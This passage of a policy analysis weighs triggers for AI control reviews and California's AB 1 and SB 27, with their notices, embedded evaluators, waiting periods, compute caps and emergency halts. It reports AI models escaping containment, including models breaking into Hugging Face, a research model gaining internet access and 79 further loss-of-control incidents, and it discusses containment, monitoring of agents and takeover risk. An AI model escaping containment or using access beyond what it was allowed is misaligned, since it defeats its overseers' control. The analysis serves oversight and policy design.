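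One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, it would be obvious if one did this. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue.

They find it much harder to answer the objection that danger may spread to developers behind the frontier. If a cheap model could help someone make a biological weapon, a billion-dollar spending threshold would miss its developer. They admit they have no very good answer for such models, and argue only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. A spending threshold probably misses more of these developers over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

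Timing is also a problem, because a large company crosses the line once and then stays above it for years. The line determines who must answer to a regulator, but not when a control review is due. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies should also report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk. This is a sensible addition, but "major decision" needs a definition. A planned jump in compute or a decision to give AI agents authority would be a natural choice. Company lines therefore work best in combination with the other triggers.

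The same question of membership would arise for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. An article in Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI, and the article proposes that it cover all frontier developers.

### Five imagined systems

The following systems are invented:

- **Laboratory model.** A leading company trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, more than ten times the current record, and lets only its own staff use it.
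- **Water plant.** A small model, trained for this one task, controls the pumps and the chlorine dose in a town's water supply.
- **Agent team.** AI agents at a leading company design and train its next model and keep the best version without anyone examining it. The training run uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and people control the tests.
- **Targeting aid.** A contractor builds software that recommends targets, using an old downloadable model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP.
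- **Hobbyist's agent.** A small model on a home computer can rewrite its own instructions, including its goals, but has no internet connection.

The compute column uses the European line of 10^25 FLOP, and the developer column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion.

| System | Compute | Successor | Own objectives | Critical setting | Developer | Is the result right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
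| Laboratory model | Fires | – | – | – | Fires | Yes |
| Water plant | – | – | – | Fires | – | Yes |
| Agent team | – | Fires | – | – | Fires | Yes |
| Targeting aid | – | – | – | Fires | – | Yes |
| Hobbyist's agent | – | – | Fires | – | – | No, a false alarm |

A rule that requires any one trigger flags all four systems that deserve a review, plus one false alarm. A rule that requires all five flags nothing. Requiring any two, which worked well in the earlier example, misses the water plant and the targeting aid.

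The triggers in the earlier example were imperfect signs of the same danger, so agreement between them was informative. The triggers here are signs of different dangers. A water plant that could poison a town is no safer if its software used little compute. It is therefore better to require either trigger when they are of different kinds. Requiring both is more useful for triggers of the same kind, where it removes obvious false alarms.

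The objectives trigger should have the same kind of minimum threshold as the successor trigger, so that it fires only when a system can change its own objectives and could also do some damage. Reviewing the hobbyist's agent would no longer be absurd if the hobbyist connected it to email and a leading company's model, although a short automated check by the model's provider would probably be enough.

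Existing laws would cover some of these systems poorly. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so it might not cover the laboratory model while the company kept it in-house. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under New York's law, companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. The contractor with the targeting aid would therefore have no duties under that law.

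### Who should notice

The developer usually knows first that a trigger has been met, because it plans the compute, grants its agents their permissions and runs the tests. It also has the most to lose from a review, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. Compute and permission triggers have less of this problem, because a company has to set budgets and access rights anyway.

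Employees can report a developer that stays silent. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer on another team who noticed agents approving their own successors might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

A cloud provider can roughly estimate a customer's compute from how many chips the customer uses, for how long and with how much electricity. For this reason, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that compute definitions could fit with rules on computing infrastructure. But the provider may not know whether the chips are training a model or running one, and it can't see the customer's plans for the model. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can track such resources to see which companies are scaling up pre-training, but that this becomes less useful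 as progress comes from other methods. A cloud provider that belongs to the developer is also a poor independent check.

The deployer, such as the water company or a military command, knows what the system is connected to and whether anyone has cancelled the manual inspections, but it usually can't tell how the developer trained the model. It should therefore be responsible for the setting triggers, and for the objectives trigger when its own staff configure the agent.

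An agency learns very little unless someone reports to it or it has the power to request information. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using these powers has 36 people. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, they could have around 60 models to watch by the end of 2026.

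The office's powers don't guarantee that it will hear about a problem early. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission has since opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on others' models, and whistleblower reports. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a model that may pose systemic risk.

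For most triggers, whoever first learns the relevant fact should have to report it, and someone with different interests should be able to check it. A developer could report its planned compute, and an independent cloud provider could confirm the figure. A water company could report a new connection, and an inspector could check the access settings.

"Both" rules need particular care because different people may know whether each condition is met. Suppose a review is due when a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP controls critical infrastructure, and a water company uses such a model to run its pumps. If the developer knows only the training compute and the company knows only how the model is used, neither may realise that a review is due. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. The water company could check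 the list before connecting a product to its pumps, as long as the supplier told it which model the product used.

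## What a trigger sets off: notices, outside review, waiting periods and halts

Once a trigger fires, the rule behind it can require anything from a short notice to a complete stop. The main consequences, from mild to severe, differ in what ends them and who decides:

| Consequence | What the developer must do | What ends it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Tell an agency what it plans or what has happened | The agency has the facts it needs | The agency |
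| Internal assessment | Examine the risks and record the result | A written finding that the risks are acceptable | The developer |
| Outside evaluation | Give independent evaluators access | The evaluators' report | The evaluators judge the system, and the developer or an agency acts on it |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of certain work | The time runs out | Whoever fixed the length beforehand |
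| Cap | Keep an activity below a limit | Evidence that safeguards have caught up | An agency |
| Halt | Stop training or using the model | Evidence that the developer has fixed the cause | The developer, an agency or a court |

A waiting period is simple to run because it ends without anyone having to judge evidence, but it may pass without anyone testing the model. A halt requires someone to judge when to impose it and when to lift it. If nobody has written down the conditions for lifting it, the developer doesn't know what to fix, and an agency under pressure may lift it too early.

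On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that together include all six measures. AB 1 covers notices, assessments, outside evaluation and emergency halts, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her own bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, adds a waiting period and a cap. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both bills.

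### Notices and internal assessments

California's existing law, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. AB 1 would cut these deadlines to 24 hours and one hour respectively. It would also cover more kinds of incident, including the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report even its models' attack on Hugging Face, and notes that much of what the public knows about such cases comes from voluntary reports. Reports written within an hour won't contain much, and some will be false alarms, but this seems acceptable because a false alarm at this level has only minor consequences.

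AB 1 would also make developers assess a model for catastrophic risk both before their own staff use it and before release. The first assessment would cover cases like OpenAI's long-task model, which misbehaved during internal use. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the two bills, explains that AB 1 lowers the compute line for a frontier model to 10^25 FLOP, defines recursive self-improvement and counts it as a catastrophic risk. A company would therefore have to consider how a model might affect the company's research before letting the model work on it.

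The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that have no product.

In an internal assessment the developer marks its own work, so it helps if a rule specifies what the developer must be able to show. For companies whose AI agents do much of the development, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose four measures in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*:

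- Staff keep a thorough understanding of how the company trains, tests and assures the safety of its models, even after agents take over the work.
- The company can detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
- The company quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated development.
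- If rapid automated progress towards catastrophic abilities becomes likely, the company secures its critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

The second measure is probably the easiest to check, since an assessor can start an unauthorised run and see whether anyone notices. The first is much harder to check, because an employee can know the purpose of every test and still not know what an agent changed in the code overnight. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes that people approve every successor system.

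### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1's most unusual provision would have the state embed independent evaluators in each large frontier developer to provide continuing oversight. Illinois, by comparison, will require a yearly audit.

Continuous presence suits the successor trigger because an evaluator who sees the access settings every week is more likely to notice a gradual handover to AI than an auditor who visits once a year. The state also assigns the evaluator, so a company can't choose a lenient one.

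Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises voluntary outside review. Amodei had compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment support Karpf's point. AB 1 partly answers the objection, because its evaluators would work under a law that also lets the state issue emergency orders.

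*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is staffing. Keeping a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, about two and a half people, at five companies all year would take 12 or 13 people. The state can surely afford that, but evaluators need skills for which the same companies pay very high salaries, and someone who hopes to work at one of them next year may hesitate to criticise it now. Banning evaluators from joining these companies for a year or two after an assignment would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

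### SB 27's waiting period

Lifland and colleagues describe SB 27 in detail. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group that advised one of the bill's sponsors. The bill's waiting period and cap would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past twelve months.

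The waiting period starts when such a developer last changes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security work. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training methods.

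The waiting period runs from the last change to the model, so further training restarts it. If the period is 90 days and a company finishes a model on 1 May but refines it on 1 June, the refined version can't do AI research until 30 August. The company would have to leave a version unchanged for the full period, which also gives evaluators a fixed version to test.

A waiting period matters most when AI is already doing most of the research. Take the earlier example of generations that each take half as long to build as the last, and suppose that a company needs each new model to build the next. The table shows the week in which each generation is ready:

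| Generation | Weeks to build | Ready without a waiting period | Ready with a 12-week period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 24 | Week 24 | Week 24 |
| Second | 12 | Week 36 | Week 48 |
| Third | 6 | Week 42 | Week 66 |
| Fourth | 3 | Week 45 | Week 81 |

The waiting period puts at least 12 weeks between generations; without it, every later generation would arrive before week 48. In practice, the company would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the delay would be smaller than the table implies.

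The main gap in the waiting period is the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who strongly support the bill, worry that a new model below this threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that a company may still use under a waiting period of several months. The company could then do its research with small new models, and the rule would barely affect it.

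The faster efficiency improves, the more serious this is. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model just under the line would match a 10^26 model from about a year earlier, so a six-month waiting period would still hold the company back. If it falls fiftyfold a year, the model would match one from about seven months earlier, and the rule would have little effect. The exemption looks unwise in either case, because it rewards companies for making small models better at AI research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

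Another gap is that a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and the results might then reach the large developer. The state could treat research done under contract for a covered developer as the developer's own, but it would struggle to catch results that arrive through a published paper or the purchase of the startup.

### SB 27's cap on research compute

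The cap would limit the share of a developer's computing power that goes into frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves both this percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. These two numbers largely determine whether SB 27 would be a mild inconvenience or one of the strictest AI laws anywhere.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also slow progress in other ways or require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on reducing risk. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that any such step would need regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. These requirements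 would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but meeting them would take time, and a company that disliked a new limit could challenge the findings.

Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' abilities, their staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and how they divide their compute. These reports would be useful even if the legislature dropped the cap.

The share is hard to measure because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose its own method of measurement. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research and half to serve customers, and the customer chips run at a lower numerical precision that allows four times as many operations per second. Research then accounts for only a fifth of the operations. A company with several kinds of chip could lower its reported share by moving jobs between them. A common conversion table for the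 main types of chip would prevent much of this.

Independent verification of the reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the reports itself and would have to enforce the cap using the companies' own figures, with whistleblowers as the main check. Lifland and colleagues worry less about this delay than about the exemption and about acting too late, but it seems at least as serious.

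Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by seeking a court order or fines. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill does not specify the percentage. At $1 million a day, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which a company spending tens of billions on computing might simply pay, so the percentage matters a great deal. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

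### Halts, and OpenAI's pause in September

Under AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one. According to Newsweek, an order could suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz describes SB 11, a third California bill, as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the senators' package includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

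On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it now uses. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

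This is close to a control review, but it was triggered by an incident rather than a compute threshold or a capability level. The pause lasted 11 days and led to changes that an outside inspector could in principle test, for example by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. The central system can stop jobs on OpenAI's own computers, but it can't stop a copy of the weights that somebody has taken elsewhere.

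OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. This pause was the company's second in just over a month. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the work resumed because the containment was sound or because each further day was expensive. Under AB 1, a state evaluator might have been on site, and the state could have ordered or extended the halt.

Bonta's office, meanwhile, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its models properly during testing. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. A lawsuit can punish bad containment and perhaps force changes, but it starts months after the event, while the incident reports and emergency orders in AB 1 are meant for the first hours.

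An emergency order should specify what evidence will end it. In a case like OpenAI's, a state could require the developer to identify how the model got out, close that route, and let an independent team try to escape by the same route. The order could also expire after, say, 30 days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, so that a cautious agency couldn't keep a model switched off indefinitely by doing nothing.

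### What the time would be for

Supporters of SB 27 mainly argue that it gains time. Lifland and colleagues think it might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. They would use the time for safety research and for negotiating stronger rules, nationally and with other countries. Larsen and Dean, two more members of the group, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

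A rough calculation gives the same answer. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve its models' abilities. Cutting that to 15% leaves a bit less than a quarter of the research compute. If the company's total compute grows about fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level in about a year, then stays about a year behind where it would have been. The delay would be shorter if researchers found ways to do more with less compute, which they would have a strong incentive to do.

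Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different argument at the launch of SB 27. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes him as saying that there are basic safety practices companies largely don't follow because nobody has the time and no company will risk falling behind. Limiting all the leading companies at once would ease that pressure. His argument is probably the more persuasive one because it doesn't depend on a forecast of when an intelligence explosion might happen. It does depend on companies using the time for safety, so the bill's minimum share of compute for risk reduction is useful.

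Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI as supporting the bills and his colleague Leo Gao as very excited about them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and said he hoped Google would support them. Mowshowitz also endorses both bills. He says that a year earlier he would have feared that a law like SB 27 would be implemented badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the situation is too urgent to avoid that risk.

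Other supporters doubt that the bill is strong enough. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and the others' medians fall later that year. If they are right, restrictions that start in April could easily come too late. Larsen and Dean also think that a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable.

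### The case against the bills

The most complete objections come from the wider debate over "pacing" (deliberately controlling how fast AI develops), which began well before either bill appeared.

One objection concerns rivals abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's reasons for thinking a stop or pause is neither feasible nor desirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Amodei supports pacing, so his reasons count more against a moratorium such as SB 11 than against a moderate cap. But a very tight cap would have much the same effect as a pause. China also doesn't seem eager to join. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

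Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable methods to steal. This is true, but the effect shrinks as Chinese laboratories rely less on American models and make more discoveries of their own. Lifland also concedes that the American lead is much shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, so the argument for SB 27 relies on an international agreement that doesn't exist yet.

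Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. SB 27 could produce a version of this problem, because companies would keep buying chips while the cap held. If the state then raised the cap from 15% back to 64%, research compute would suddenly grow more than fourfold, the kind of leap a control review is supposed to prevent. The office could avoid this by using its quarterly reviews to relax the cap in small steps.

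Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing than to a pause, and expects governments to try it sooner or later. He objects that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that supporting it is much easier than defending any of the many flawed ways of doing it. SB 27 is more concrete than most proposals, but legislators are being asked to support it even though it doesn't specify the percentage for its cap or the length of its delay.

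A cap on the share of compute also affects companies unevenly. Mowshowitz reports that an AI researcher who posts as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27, because he is worried about fractional compute caps. A company with a large customer business can do a lot of research within 15% of its compute, and can do more by giving away free use to increase its total compute. A company with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle. The rule would therefore favour the biggest sellers of AI, and might punish a cautious laboratory that sold nothing until it was sure its models were safe. An absolute cap would avoid this, but the state would have to keep changing it as chips improved.

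Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a company near its limit would call such work safety. Any rule that favours one kind of research encourages this relabelling. Evaluators inside the company could catch the obvious cases, but many projects belong in both categories.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI-driven medical research would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, so a year's delay would lead to about a million more deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people. The delay would then prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Supporters would consider that easy to achieve. An opponent can accept the arithmetic and still doubt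 that a year of slower research would lower the chance at all, especially if less careful developers used the year to catch up. The main disagreement about the bill is whether delay would lower the risk, and the monthly reports would not settle that.

The Office of Emergency Services, which would be in charge under SB 27, mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It would steer the pace of an industry in which a few months make a large difference, and until late 2028 it would rely on compute figures that nobody independent had checked. The state would need to hire specialists before the office used its wider powers in July 2027.

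Mowshowitz expects some people to object that the bills would protect the leading companies from competition. He replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to the leading laboratories and would put them at a disadvantage. His reply is convincing for SB 27, because of its $1 billion condition, but less convincing for AB 1. Some of AB 1's duties apply to every developer above 10^25 FLOP, and more developers cross that threshold each year.

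AB 1 has the stronger case because it relies on disclosure and independent scrutiny, and reserves its harshest measure for emergencies. SB 27's waiting period directly addresses the use of unexamined models to build new ones, so it is also worth having if legislators remove the exemption for small models. The cap is the most doubtful part, though it would be much easier to defend if verification began on the same day.

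### The calendar and Congress

California's new legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, less than three months before SB 27's restrictions are supposed to start. California bills normally take effect the following January, and an earlier date requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, would also have to sign the bill, and Adler has publicly urged him to make it a priority.

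Congress might override some of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and block, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. If the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has not become law when the next Congress begins on 3 January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

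The argument for federal rules is that the leading developers sell their models throughout the country, and several sets of limits with different definitions would be a nuisance for them and might not make anyone else safer. It is also strange for one state's emergency office to decide how fast a national industry moves. Bonta replies that California must act urgently and that he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress. Mowshowitz also thinks asking people to wait for a federal bill is no longer credible.

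If Congress passed the draft in July 2027, the three-year override would last until July 2030. If the training compute of the largest models grew fourfold a year, it would increase 64-fold in that time. Congress could avoid a gap by overriding a state's duty only once a federal duty of the same kind was in force. A national incident-reporting rule would then replace California's, while the state's embedded evaluators would stay until Congress provided federal ones.
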